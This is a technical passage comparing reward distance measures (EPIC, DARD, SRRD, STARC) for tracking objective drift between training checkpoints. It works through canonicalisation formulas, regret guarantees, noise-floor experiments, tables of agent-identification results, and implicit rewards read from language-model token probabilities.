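Skalse and colleagues object that DARD, although designed for a known environment, can still depend on the rewards of impossible steps. In their example, the agent moves through three states in a fixed cycle, whichever of its two actions it takes. Two reward functions give 0 for every possible step. On impossible steps, one gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other does the reverse. Every policy earns 0 under either function, so both rank all policies equally, yet the DARD distance between them is positive. With equal weight on all states and actions, it is about 0.998, close to the maximum.

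The example depends on how Skalse and colleagues define the coverage. They draw the two ends of each step independently, so the comparison includes impossible steps. Wulfe and colleagues draw steps from actual behaviour. In the cycle, that would leave only possible steps, and both canonical rewards would be zero everywhere. The objection still holds in other environments, such as the delivery robot's, where changing only the rewards for leaving the office would change the canonical reward for climbing the stairs.

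Skalse and colleagues raise several other doubts about DARD. Its last term depends on s and s′ together, whereas a potential depends on a single state, so the canonical reward might not rank policies the same way as the original. Canonicalising twice may give a different result from canonicalising once. DARD also has no regret bound, and it doesn't remove redistribution, so the robot's redistributed reward would be at a positive distance from the original.

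In small random environments with randomly generated rewards, the correlation with regret was 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. The small difference makes sense because DARD's advantage in the earlier experiments came from avoiding the errors of learned rewards, and these rewards were not learned.

### When most steps are missing

DARD assumes that someone can query the reward for any step the transition model produces, but often the only rewards available are those recorded from past behaviour. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10 by 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable steps between cells. An agent that moves one cell at a time can take fewer than 400 of them.

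Missing steps make canonicalisation incomplete. For example, if half the steps out of state s have no recorded reward, the usual EPIC estimate still divides by the full number of steps, so it removes only half the potential of s and leaves the rest in the canonical reward.

The team demonstrated this in simulations with eight states and one action. Each reward was a constant 1 plus shaping from random potentials between -20 and 20. Since these rewards differ only by shaping, the canonical reward for any step should always be 0. Over 1,000 simulations, the standard deviation of EPIC's canonical reward for one step was 0 when no steps were missing, 2.84 when about 33% were missing, and 7.36 when about 77% were missing. At about 77%, the leftover shaping was several times larger than the underlying reward. The values from DARD and SRRD varied less.

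SRRD has eight terms:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S₁)] − E[R(s, A, S₂)] − γE[R(S₃, A, S₄)]
+ γ²E[R(S₁, A, S₅)] − γE[R(S₂, A, S₆)] + γE[R(S₃, A, S₆)] − γ²E[R(S₄, A, S₅)]

| Set | States in it |
|---|---|
| S₁ | those that follow s′ |
| S₂ | those that follow s, except where a run ends |
| S₃ | all those where a recorded step starts |
| S₄ | those that follow S₃ |
| S₅ | those that follow S₁ |
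| S₆ | those that follow S₂ |

The first line combines EPIC and DARD. It uses the states that actually follow s and s′ and centres the result on the whole record. By itself, it would leave the potentials of S₁, S₂, S₃ and S₄ in the result. Each term on the second line removes one of these and adds the potential of S₅ or S₆, and these added potentials cancel in pairs.

The first six terms follow steps the agent can take. The last two combine states that may not be connected, but they always include some real steps, because S₂ is part of S₃ and S₁ is part of S₄.

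Nyanhongo and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much shaping can remain when steps are missing, relative to the largest possible canonical reward. The limit is lowest for SRRD, twice as high for DARD and three times as high for EPIC. SRRD has the lowest relative limit only because its formula has more terms, which raises the largest possible canonical reward. The remaining shaping itself has the same worst-case limit for all three distances, twice the largest potential. The theorem is therefore weaker support for SRRD than it seems, and Nyanhongo and colleagues concede that it may not predict the order in practice.

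SRRD also has a regret bound like EPIC's, with a factor of 32 instead of 16. The proof assumes that S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution. Under this assumption, SRRD changes a reward only by shaping it, which addresses one of the criticisms of DARD.

The better evidence comes from experiments by Nyanhongo and colleagues. In 20 by 20 versions of a grid and of Bouncing Balls, they recorded steps from a reward and from a shaped version of it, then measured the distance between the two records. The correct distance was 0. SRRD approached it with the fewest recorded steps, followed by DARD and then EPIC. When the agent could move only to adjacent cells, fewer than 10% of conceivable steps appeared in the records, and EPIC did little better than comparing the rewards without canonicalisation. Adding enough random noise to one of the rewards removed the differences between the methods.

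Another test suggests that the noise floor, the distance an estimator reports for two equivalent rewards, is worryingly high. The team used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward for an agent in a 15 by 15 grid, then compared two shaped samples of that reward. SRRD gave a distance of about 0.58 even with every possible step included, and between 0.56 and 0.64 across sampling methods. EPIC and DARD gave 0.63 to 0.70, barely below the value for unrelated rewards. In experiments by Wulfe and colleagues, shaped rewards had a DARD distance of 0 because the researchers could query them on any step. A language-model checkpoint can give token probabilities for any text, so missing rewards should be less of a problem than impossible steps.

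### Telling agents apart by their rewards

Nyanhongo and colleagues also ran the experiment that comes closest to testing whether two policies share an objective. They recorded the behaviour of several agents, inferred many reward functions from each agent's recordings, and tested whether distances between the rewards could identify which agent a reward came from. For each reward in a test set, a classifier found the nearest rewards in a training set and chose the agent that appeared most often among them. They trained on 70% of the rewards, tested on the rest, and repeated this 200 times with different splits.

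These experiments used three methods of inverse reinforcement learning. Maximum entropy (Maxent) finds a reward whose policy matches the recorded behaviour and is otherwise as random as possible. AIRL is the adversarial method from the maze experiments. Preferential-Trajectory IRL (PTIRL) finds a reward that gives an agent's own recordings higher scores than those of the other agents. "Manual" rewards came from a fixed formula, a game's score or completion of a task.

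The table gives the percentage of correct identifications. "Direct" is the Pearson distance with no canonicalisation.

| Domain | Reward | SRRD | DARD | EPIC | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld (10 agents) | Manual | 75.8 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| | Maxent | 70.0 | 68.9 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
| | AIRL | 86.2 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 82.3 |
| | PTIRL | 86.0 | 83.4 | 84.2 | 82.2 |
| Bouncing Balls (10 agents) | Manual | 55.2 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
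| | Maxent | 49.9 | 50.8 | 46.0 | 39.7 |
| | AIRL | 56.3 | 49.8 | 46.1 | 41.2 |
| | PTIRL | 72.4 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 70.3 |
| Drone Combat (10 teams) | Manual | 73.9 | 66.2 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| | Maxent | 76.7 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 70.3 |
| | AIRL | 93.8 | 92.3 | 90.7 | 90.1 |
| | PTIRL | 78.3 | 65.1 | 63.7 | 52.5 |
| StarCraft II (10 teams) | Manual | 76.5 | 69.5 | 67.4 | 65.5 |
| | Maxent | 74.8 | 73.9 | 74.1 | 72.3 |
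| | AIRL | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.3 | 75.1 |
| | PTIRL | 79.8 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 77.2 |
| Montezuma's Revenge (3 skill levels) | Manual | 73.5 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 66.4 |
| | Maxent | 71.2 | 68.7 | 69.1 | 67.8 |
| | AIRL | 72.3 | 69.8 | 71.4 | 68.2 |
| | PTIRL | 70.2 | 70.6 | 69.6 | 68.2 |
| Robomimic robot arm (3 kinds of operator) | Manual | 82.4 | 79.5 | 80.3 | 78.2 |
| | Maxent | 89.8 | 79.5 | 86.8 | 82.3 |
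| | AIRL | 91.8 | 86.3 | 87.1 | 85.9 |
| | PTIRL | 84.2 | 83.1 | 83.6 | 80.3 |
| MIMIC-IV hospital records (5 patient groups) | Manual | 59.2 | 57.3 | 56.5 | 53.5 |
| | Maxent | 60.2 | 53.9 | 59.1 | 57.8 |
| | AIRL | 63.3 | 57.6 | 60.7 | 56.5 |
| | PTIRL | 60.9 | 60.3 | 61.4 | 58.9 |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time with ten agents and 33% with three. For the hospital records, always naming the largest group would be right 46% of the time, since it has 187 of the 409 patients. Most of the results are therefore well above chance, but the hospital results are only modestly above it.

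SRRD did best in 23 of the 28 rows. Its advantage was statistically significant over the direct comparison in all 28 rows, over EPIC in 22 and over DARD in 24. These tests overstate the certainty because they treat the 200 splits as independent, although the splits reuse the same rewards.

Canonicalisation improved accuracy only modestly. Averaged over the 21 rows with inferred rewards, accuracy was 68.4% for the direct comparison, 71.3% for both EPIC and DARD, and 74.5% for SRRD. The method used to infer the rewards often mattered more. In Bouncing Balls, for example, SRRD's accuracy was 49.9% with Maxent and 72.4% with PTIRL. PTIRL may have an unfair advantage, because it builds a contrast with the other agents into each reward.

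Identifying an agent is also different from identifying its objective. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the three groups were human players with high, medium and low scores. They were presumably all trying to do well, yet the distances separated them with about 70% accuracy. Similarly, a language model that had only become more skilled could look as if its objective had changed.

The results with game scores are a stronger warning against comparing two checkpoints using each one's own outputs. In Drone Combat and StarCraft II, the same scoring rule applied to every team, so the true distance between any two teams' rewards was zero. SRRD still picked the right team out of ten 73.9% and 76.5% of the time, and even the direct comparison did so 67.1% and 65.5% of the time. The classifier was evidently responding to which situations each team got into. Researchers could likewise mistake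 a difference in checkpoints' outputs for a difference in their rewards, so they should evaluate both rewards on one shared set of texts.

### The cost in reward evaluations

The usual estimates of all three distances use a batch of N_V steps to compare and a batch of N_M state-action pairs for the averages. EPIC's last average is the same for every step, so it only has to be computed once, and the total computation is of order max(N_V N_M, N_M²). In DARD and SRRD, the averages over two sets of states change from step to step, which raises the computation to order N_V N_M².

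For example, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used 1,024 steps and 128 samples for canonicalisation. For EPIC, that is about 131,000 evaluations of each reward function. DARD or SRRD with the same batches could take 16.8 million, or 128 times as many.

The actual number of evaluations can be lower, because only some of the sampled states follow any given step. In Bouncing Balls, Wulfe and colleagues used 100,000 steps, 64 actions and one predicted next state per action, so DARD needed about 410 million evaluations. Their EPIC estimate used the same batch sizes as in the maze experiments and needed more than a billion.

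Nyanhongo and colleagues did not test SRRD against the STARC distances. They argue that the best-performing STARC distances require estimating the long-run value of a policy, which can take about as much computation as the training that reward distances are meant to avoid.

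## STARC and the search for a distance that tracks regret

EPIC and DARD can both put two rewards far apart even when the rewards rank every policy identically in a given environment. Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on regret for EPIC, but it covers only optimal policies, and DARD has no proven limit. Skalse and colleagues designed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances published at ICLR in 2024, to fix both faults. They proved that in any one finite environment, a STARC distance is small exactly when the worst possible regret is small. But the distance can be hard to estimate. In their one test on continuous control, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.897 on a scale from 0 to 2, when it should have been 0.

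### The three parts of a STARC distance

The parts are a canonicalisation function c, a norm n and a metric m. The function c must be linear, and it may change a reward only by shaping and redistribution. It must also give two rewards the same canonical form exactly when they differ only in those two ways. The canonical forms of EPIC and DARD don't qualify, because neither removes redistribution. Dividing by the norm then removes scale, and the metric compares the results:

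d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂)), where s(R) = c(R) / n(c(R))

A canonical reward that is zero everywhere stays zero. The usual choices for n and m are straight-line length (L₂) and the sum of absolute values (L₁).

For c, the practical choice is value-adjusted levelling, or VAL:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

S′ is the random state that action a leads to, and V(s) is one fixed policy's expected return from state s under R. The s′ on the left doesn't appear on the right, so every next state of an action gets the same score, and redistribution disappears. Shaping also disappears, because adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward lowers V(s) by Φ(s) in every state, and the two changes cancel.

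The terms R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) average to Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a once and following the fixed policy afterwards. VAL is therefore Q(s, a) − V(s), called the advantage of the action, which measures how much better it is to take that action than to let the policy choose. The delivery robot's canonical scores were advantages for a policy that chooses actions by coin toss: +1.375 for the lift, −1.375 for the stairs, +5 for climbing and −5 for quitting.

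Any fixed policy will do, but Skalse and colleagues note that it must be the same one for every reward. Using different policies is an easy mistake with checkpoints, since each checkpoint is itself a policy. Suppose the robot's original reward is canonicalised a second time, using "stairs, then climb" instead of coin tosses. The scores become +0.5 for the lift, 0 for the stairs, 0 for climbing and −10 for quitting. After rescaling, the L₂ distance between the two versions of the same reward is 0.79 instead of 0.

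With L₂ for both n and m, the distance runs from 0 to 2, and unrelated rewards are √2 (about 1.41) apart. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, halve the distance so that it runs from 0 to 1, like the Pearson distance. They put unrelated rewards at about 0.5 on this scale, but their formula gives 0.71. A distance of 0.5 is the distance between a reward that gives all policies the same value and any reward that doesn't.

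### Soundness and completeness

Suppose policy π₂ has an expected return under R₂ at least as high as that of π₁. Someone who trusts R₂ might then switch from π₁ to π₂ and lose J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂), where J₁ is the expected return under R₁. Worst-case regret is the largest such loss over all pairs of policies, divided by the gap between the highest and lowest expected returns under R₁.

A distance d is sound if worst-case regret is at most U · d(R₁, R₂) for some constant U, and complete if worst-case regret is at least L · d(R₁, R₂) for some positive constant L. The constants may depend on the environment but not on the rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete.

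This is a stricter kind of regret than comparing best policies. The best policy for the robot's reward with the lift toll earns only 0.5 less than the maximum under the original reward. But "lift, then climb" earns 9.5 under the original reward, while a policy that takes the stairs and then climbs five times out of six earns 7.5. With the toll, both earn 7.5, so someone using the toll reward would have no reason to prefer either. The worst-case regret is therefore 2 out of a possible 9.5, or 21%. The L₂ distance between the two rewards is 0.19.

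For drift tracking, soundness would make a small distance reassuring, provided U is not too large. Completeness makes a large distance somewhat informative. It guarantees that the two rewards disagree badly about some pair of policies, but a training run may never produce either policy.

Any two distances that are both sound and complete must agree up to constant factors. If d₁ is complete, then L₁ · d₁ is at most the worst-case regret. If d₂ is sound, that regret is at most U₂ · d₂. So d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂, and swapping d₁ and d₂ gives a bound in the other direction. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates this result, called bilipschitz equivalence. Skalse and colleagues conclude that we should not expect to improve substantially on STARC.

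That conclusion is about guarantees. In practice, two distances that stay within a factor of three of each other can still rank two checkpoints differently by how far they moved. Even in the robot example, the ratio of worst-case regret to L₂ distance is about 1.09 for the toll reward and 0.5 for the street reward.

### The angle between two rewards

These proofs treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each step, with later steps discounted. For "lift, then climb", the coordinates are 0.5 for riding the lift to the office, 0.5 for getting stuck at the landing and 0.45 for climbing. Multiplying each coordinate by its step's reward and adding the results gives the expected return, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.45 × 10 = 9.5. A reward is therefore a direction, and points further along it have a higher expected return. The points for all policies fill a solid with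 flat faces. Canonicalisation removes shaping and redistribution, which don't change the order of the points.

The remaining part of each reward is an arrow. The robot's arrows have two free numbers, the lift's score and the score for climbing, because the scores in each state sum to zero. The original reward is (1.375, 5), the toll reward is (0.375, 5) and the street reward is (−1.125, −5). The toll reward is 11 degrees from the original, and the street reward is 177 degrees from it, almost the opposite direction. Doubling a reward lengthens its arrow without changing its direction. Every STARC distance is equivalent, up to constants, to the angle between two rewards after projecting them onto the space that contains the solid.

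The angle also explains the regret. Along a line through the solid on which R₂ stays constant, R₁ also stays constant if it points the same way as R₂. If the arrows are at an angle, R₁ changes along the line, and it changes more the closer the angle is to 90 degrees. The policies at the two ends of the line are then equally good under R₂ but not under R₁, as with the two policies that both earn 7.5 after the toll.

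To prove completeness, Skalse and colleagues fit a small ball inside the solid and use its diameter as the length of the line. The constant L therefore shrinks when the solid is thin in some direction. A language model with a limited context window has only finitely many possible texts, so the theorems apply to it, but nothing guarantees that the constants will be a useful size.

### Where EPIC fails, and what it was built for

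EPIC fails both tests in the example of the robot's broken lift. Adding a bonus of 100 to the original reward when the lift reaches the office, and a penalty of 100 when it gets stuck, changes no policy's expected return, because the two outcomes are equally likely and cancel out. The table compares three pairs of rewards, using EPIC with equal weight on the five possible steps, as before, and the halved L₂ version of the STARC distance.

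| First reward | Second reward | Worst-case regret | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original with lift toll | 21% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Original, with bonus and penalty | Original, with bonus and penalty swapped | 0% | 0.998 | 0 |
| Original, with bonus and penalty | Negated original, with the same bonus and penalty | 100% | 0.06 | 1 |

The rewards in the second row rank all policies identically, yet EPIC puts them almost as far apart as possible. Skalse and Abate prove that, starting from any reward, redistribution alone can bring the EPIC distance between two equivalent rewards arbitrarily close to 1, so EPIC is not complete. The rewards in the third row rank policies in opposite orders, but EPIC puts these rewards close together because their shared bonus and penalty dominate the correlation. Increasing the bonus can bring the distance arbitrarily close to 0, so EPIC is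 not sound either.

The regret bound that Gleave and colleagues proved for EPIC still holds here because it includes the size of the reward as a factor. That size is about 67 in the third row, while the best and worst policies differ by only 9.5. Skalse and colleagues argue that regret should be compared with that difference, because the share of the available reward that someone might lose is what matters. This seems right for judging drift within one environment.

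EPIC was built for a different purpose, though, and the bound that Gleave and colleagues proved holds even when the environment changes. If an engineer repairs the lift, the rewards in the second row give 110 and −90 for riding it, and an EPIC distance of 0.998 would have been a justified warning. The STARC distance of 0 is correct only while the lift is broken. Skalse and Abate give a similar example of a grid where two rewards are equivalent while the agent may slip diagonally, but become exact opposites once it stops slipping.

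Even by its own standard, EPIC separates some rewards that it shouldn't. Skalse and colleagues construct a pair of rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment but have a positive EPIC distance. In the robot's version, one reward gives 1 if the lift reaches the office and 0.1 if it stops at the landing, the other swaps these two values, and both give 0 for everything else. Both rewards favour policies that ride the lift more often, however the lift behaves, but their EPIC distance is 0.78.

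STARC is also specific to one discount factor. Raising the reward for entering the landing by 0.9x and lowering the reward for leaving it by x is harmless shaping when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.91, the same change makes going to the landing worth 0.01x less, which outweighs everything else if x is large enough. Skalse and Abate prove that, for this reason, inferring a reward from behaviour with a slightly wrong discount factor cannot guarantee a halved distance below 0.5 from the true reward. They prove the same for a slightly wrong model of the environment. The proofs use extreme rewards, so typical errors may be much smaller. Even so, anyone comparing checkpoints should use the same discount factor and environment for the whole series.

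### The test on 49,152 pairs of rewards

To test whether the theory matters in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated 192 random environments, each with 32 states and four actions. In each environment, they drew 16 pairs of random rewards and moved from the first reward of each pair to the second in 16 equal steps, comparing every intermediate reward with the first, for a total of 49,152 comparisons. They needed the intermediate rewards because two random rewards are nearly always unrelated. These rewards also resemble a series of checkpoints that drift steadily away from a reference model.

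For each comparison, the team computed the best policy for each reward, measured how much that policy lost under the other reward as a share of the possible range, and averaged the two losses. This average is milder than the worst-case regret in the theorems. The team correlated it with 223 measures (one of which was regret itself), made by combining different canonical forms, norms and metrics. "VAL without levelling" in the table removes shaping but not redistribution, so it is not a STARC distance.

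| Canonical form | L₂ for both | L₁ for both | Range over all norms and metrics | No rescaling, L₂ metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | −0.048 to 0.633 | 0.304 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.052 to 0.830 | 0.122 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.095 to 0.861 | 0.125 |
| VAL without levelling | 0.782 | 0.800 | −0.044 to 0.876 | 0.123 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 to 0.873 | 0.146 |

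With L₂ as both the norm and the metric, VAL accounts for about 73% of the variance in regret, and EPIC and DARD account for about 61% each. Nyanhongo and colleagues call the improvement marginal, which slightly understates it.

Still, much of the gap comes from the choice of norm. DARD reaches 0.861 with L₁ for rescaling and an L₁ metric that weights steps by their likelihood, slightly better than STARC with L₂. VAL without levelling gets the highest score, 0.876, with the same rescaling and metric. Skalse and colleagues suggest that weighting by likelihood has much the same effect as removing redistribution, because it ignores impossible steps.

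VAL's clearer advantage is that it is less sensitive to the choice of norm. Its correlation with regret never fell below 0.707 when the rewards were rescaled, whereas EPIC's fell to 0.052 with one combination of norms. This matters for language models because nobody has regret measurements to help choose the norm. The rescaled VAL distances are all STARC distances with the same guarantees, yet their correlations range from 0.707 to 0.873, so the equivalence theorem does not ensure that they track regret equally well.

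These environments were small enough to compute everything exactly, and the rewards were known.

### The noise floor in Reacher

The second experiment used Reacher, the simulated robot arm from the DARD experiments, here with 11 numbers describing the state and two describing the action. Skalse and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate V for a policy that acts at random, then used sampled steps to estimate the L₂ norm and distance. They compared the true reward, which penalises distance from the target and large actions, with four others. The last column below converts each estimate d into the correlation it implies, 1 − d²/2.

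| Reward compared with the true one | Exact distance | Estimate | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0.897 | 0.60 |
| Added second target, with a fifth of the weight | Not known | 1.257 | 0.21 |
| Random | About 1.41 | 1.378 | 0.05 |
| Negated | 2 | 1.706 | −0.46 |

The estimates are in the expected order, and Skalse and colleagues consider that enough for ranking rewards. But the values are far off. The shaped copy is at 0.45 on the halved scale, while EPIC's estimates for shaped pairs in the PointMass task were below 0.001. The second target is also worrying because it changes the reward only modestly, yet its estimate is much nearer to the random reward's than to the shaped copy's.

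Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimate is too high because it sums absolute values, which makes all noise count as positive. This is right for the shaped copy, where the exact distance is 0 and errors in the two canonical rewards can only push them apart. But the estimate for the negated reward is too low. VAL is linear, so negating a reward negates its canonical form, and the exact distance is 2. That is the maximum, so errors can only bring the two closer.

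Independent errors offer a simpler explanation for both cases. They make any two rewards look less related than they are, whether the rewards agree or oppose each other, and so pull the estimate towards √2, the distance between unrelated rewards. If the errors in each canonical reward were about 82% as large as the reward itself, two equivalent rewards would appear to be 0.897 apart, as the shaped copy did, and two opposite ones 1.79 apart, not far from the measured 1.706.

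Neighbouring checkpoints are probably close together, so noise would mostly inflate the distance between them. With errors 10% as large as the canonical reward, two equivalent rewards appear 0.14 apart, and with errors of 20% they appear 0.28 apart. The measured distance could therefore double during fine-tuning even if the objective stayed the same, because later checkpoints' rewards are harder to estimate. Skalse and colleagues' defence of the ranking depends on the noise being similar for every reward. Someone tracking drift would need to check whether this holds across checkpoints, for example by estimating each checkpoint's reward twice with separately trained value networks and separate samples. A rise in distance would count as evidence of drift only if it clearly exceeded the distance between these repeated estimates.

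Rescaling also causes a problem when a model has hardly any preference. A reward and its negation are always at the maximum STARC distance, however small they are. But if both are tiny, an agent whose choices depend smoothly on reward will behave almost identically under either. Skalse and Abate prove that considering only rewards of one fixed size doesn't solve this, since nearly all of that size can come from shaping and redistribution. Two checkpoints with almost the same behaviour can therefore be far apart, and a shift from choosing an option 50.1% of the time to 49.9% could look like a complete reversal.

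### The cost of a value function

Nyanhongo and colleagues object that computing V can take about as much computation as training a policy. It requires an iterative calculation in a small environment and training a neural network in a large one.

Skalse and colleagues had already given the main reply, which is that V is the value function of a fixed policy, so estimating it requires no exploration or policy improvement. The policy can be any convenient one, such as acting at random. The method needs only sampled steps, not a formula for the environment's behaviour. The computation also grows with the number of rewards rather than the number of comparisons, so 20 checkpoints would need only 20 value functions to compare all 190 pairs.

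They also suggest computing V in a simpler environment built for the purpose, as a shortcut. This removes shaping but does not, in general, remove redistribution. If someone computes V for the robot as though the lift always worked, the original and redistributed rewards no longer have the same canonical form, because the rewards that average out in the real building don't do so in the simplified one.

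On balance, the reply answers the objection that STARC amounts to training a policy, but the computation required is still significant because each reward needs its own value network. The Reacher estimates were poor even with a small network and a simple task, and using less compute to train V would probably raise the noise floor further. The choice of fixed policy would also matter more for text than for a robot arm, because a policy that picks tokens at random writes gibberish.

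## Rewards read from a checkpoint's own token probabilities

The least compute-intensive way to get a reward from a checkpoint's token probabilities is to compare them with those of a fixed reference model. The result, which researchers call the implicit reward, is positive for tokens that the checkpoint makes more probable than the reference model does and negative for tokens that it makes less probable.

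Computing the implicit reward requires no extra training. Comparing the implicit rewards of two checkpoints can distinguish a model that has become more decisive from one that has started to favour different answers. But every model has an implicit reward, including one that is bad at arithmetic, so a large distance doesn't establish that the objective has changed.

### Text generation as a decision process

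Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give a small example of text generation as a decision process. The state is a window with seven slots, and the prompt "The color of the sky" fills five of them. The model chooses "is" for the sixth slot and then "blue" for the last. The process stops when the window is full or when the model reaches its token limit or chooses an end token.

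The next state is always the current text s with the new token a appended, written sa. Since s and a determine the next state, a reward on text needs only two arguments, R(s, a).

Sun and van der Schaar note that text generation has no built-in reward, such as winning a game, so developers have to obtain the reward from data. They also interpret the discount factor γ as a preference about length. With γ = 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens earns the same reward as one of 300, while a lower γ favours the shorter answer. Training on human feedback typically uses γ = 1, and so do the calculations below unless γ appears in them.

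### From a policy back to a reward

When developers use reinforcement learning on human preferences, they usually penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, such as the SFT checkpoint. For a prompt x and an answer y, the model maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. The parameter β sets how costly it is to move away. Exactly one policy maximises this objective:

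π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The policy affects only the second term, which is at its best when π equals π*. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) by applying this formula to preference pairs. They assume that the chance of a person preferring one answer to the other depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so log Z(x) cancels, and developers can train the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Someone studying a finished checkpoint can use the formula in reverse to read a reward from its probabilities.

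The same idea works for single tokens, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show:

β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V*(sa) − V*(s)

V*(s) is the highest expected total reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, that a policy can get from text s onwards. The two V* terms are potential shaping with V* as the potential, so the implicit reward is a shaped version of the original reward.

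*From r to Q* illustrates this with a single example chosen for display, a summary of an online post about a job offer. The post's writer expected a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and was offered 38,000. The researchers changed the offer in the summary to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position, then computed each token's implicit reward for a 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model. The rewards changed mainly at the two false details, although training had compared only whole summaries.

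The derivation assumes that the checkpoint is the optimal policy for some reward, given this reference model and this β. Real training stops before reaching that optimum, and some reinforcement learning runs have no KL penalty. In these cases the formula still returns the reward for which the checkpoint would be optimal, but that may differ from the reward developers trained on. Not knowing β matters less, because β only scales the reward and the distances ignore scale.

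### Supervised fine-tuning as reward learning

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Imitation* that SFT learns a reward even though it trains only on example answers. They prove that the usual SFT objective is a special case of inverse soft Q-learning (IQ-Learn), an inverse reinforcement learning method that looks for a reward under which the example behaviour is optimal. On this view, log π_SFT(a|s) is a shaped version of that reward.

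Maximising that quantity directly fails for a simple reason. Log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token can only lower an answer's total, and the model learns to stop early. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability from a checkpoint saved halfway through the same SFT run:

r̂(s, a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

They tested this reward on four base models. After SFT on 100,000 examples, they trained each model further by reinforcement learning on the same prompts, with r̂ as the reward. GPT-4o then compared each resulting model's answers with those of its SFT version. The table shows how often, in per cent, GPT-4o preferred the further-trained model on three sets of prompts. The last column gives scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, with the SFT model's score in brackets.

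| Base model | Subtracted | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Half-trained checkpoint | 60.6 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 6.01 (5.74) |
| | Nothing | 49.8 | 46.4 | 46.0 | 5.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Half-trained checkpoint | 57.3 | 55.2 | 59.8 | 7.29 (6.83) |
| | Nothing | 46.6 | 44.9 | 45.7 | 6.59 |
| Mistral 7B | Half-trained checkpoint | 61.0 | 60.7 | 59.3 | 5.65 (5.23) |
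| | Nothing | 44.5 | 40.3 | 42.7 | 5.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Half-trained checkpoint | 66.7 | 58.9 | 66.8 | 5.54 (5.32) |
| | Nothing | 50.6 | 48.1 | 48.8 | 5.26 |

The reward improved all four models when the half-trained checkpoint served as the reference, but made most of them worse without a reference. The best results came from a checkpoint near the middle of the run. Li and colleagues explain that an early reference inflates the rewards and makes them noisier, while a late one is so close to the final model that little signal remains.

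Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give another reason to doubt rewards without a reference. They extracted rewards from models trained to summarise, translate or solve maths problems, and checked whether answers with a higher total reward also scored better on the task. The rank correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04 for models trained by ordinary next-token prediction, and between 0.17 and 0.65 for an IQ-Learn variant that penalises large rewards and also trains on some of the model's own outputs.

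Wulfmeier and colleagues also derive ordinary SFT as the special case of IQ-Learn in which that penalty is zero. So the equivalence is correct, but in their tests that case gave rewards with almost no information about quality. Li and colleagues prove that an accurate policy implies an accurate reward, but their proof requires a strongly convex penalty on rewards. Their equivalence with SFT assumes no penalty, so the proof doesn't cover rewards read from an ordinary SFT model.

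The better evidence for r̂ is that training on it produced answers GPT-4o preferred. By the token-level formula, r̂ is the reward that would make the final model optimal minus the one that would make the half-trained model optimal, apart from shaping. It therefore describes how the second half of training changed the model, and training on it moves the model further in the same direction. Li and colleagues interpret that change as "incremental competence" gained during SFT, but someone tracking drift could compute r̂ from the same two checkpoints and call it a change of objective.

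### Shaping that EPIC and DARD leave behind

Implicit rewards contain shaping by V*, which differs between checkpoints, so any comparison has to remove the shaping. EPIC and DARD, as defined, cannot do this for a reward on text.

Shaping a text reward adds γΦ(sa) − Φ(s) to R(s, a). EPIC averages the reward over random next states, but a text reward does not depend on the sampled state, so its shaping term always uses the potential of sa, the text that the token actually produces. The table shows how shaping changes each term of the two canonical forms, with s′ = sa. A and A′ are separate random tokens. Wulfe and colleagues write A for both random tokens in DARD's last term, but read literally, that would make the second token repeat the first.

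| Term | Change in EPIC | Change in DARD |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the step | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| Average reward after s′ | γ²E[Φ(s′A)] − γΦ(s′) | γ²E[Φ(s′A)] − γΦ(s′) |
| Average reward after s | Φ(s) − γE[Φ(sA)] | Φ(s) − γE[Φ(sA)] |
| Last term | a constant | γE[Φ(sA)] − γ²E[Φ(sAA′)] |
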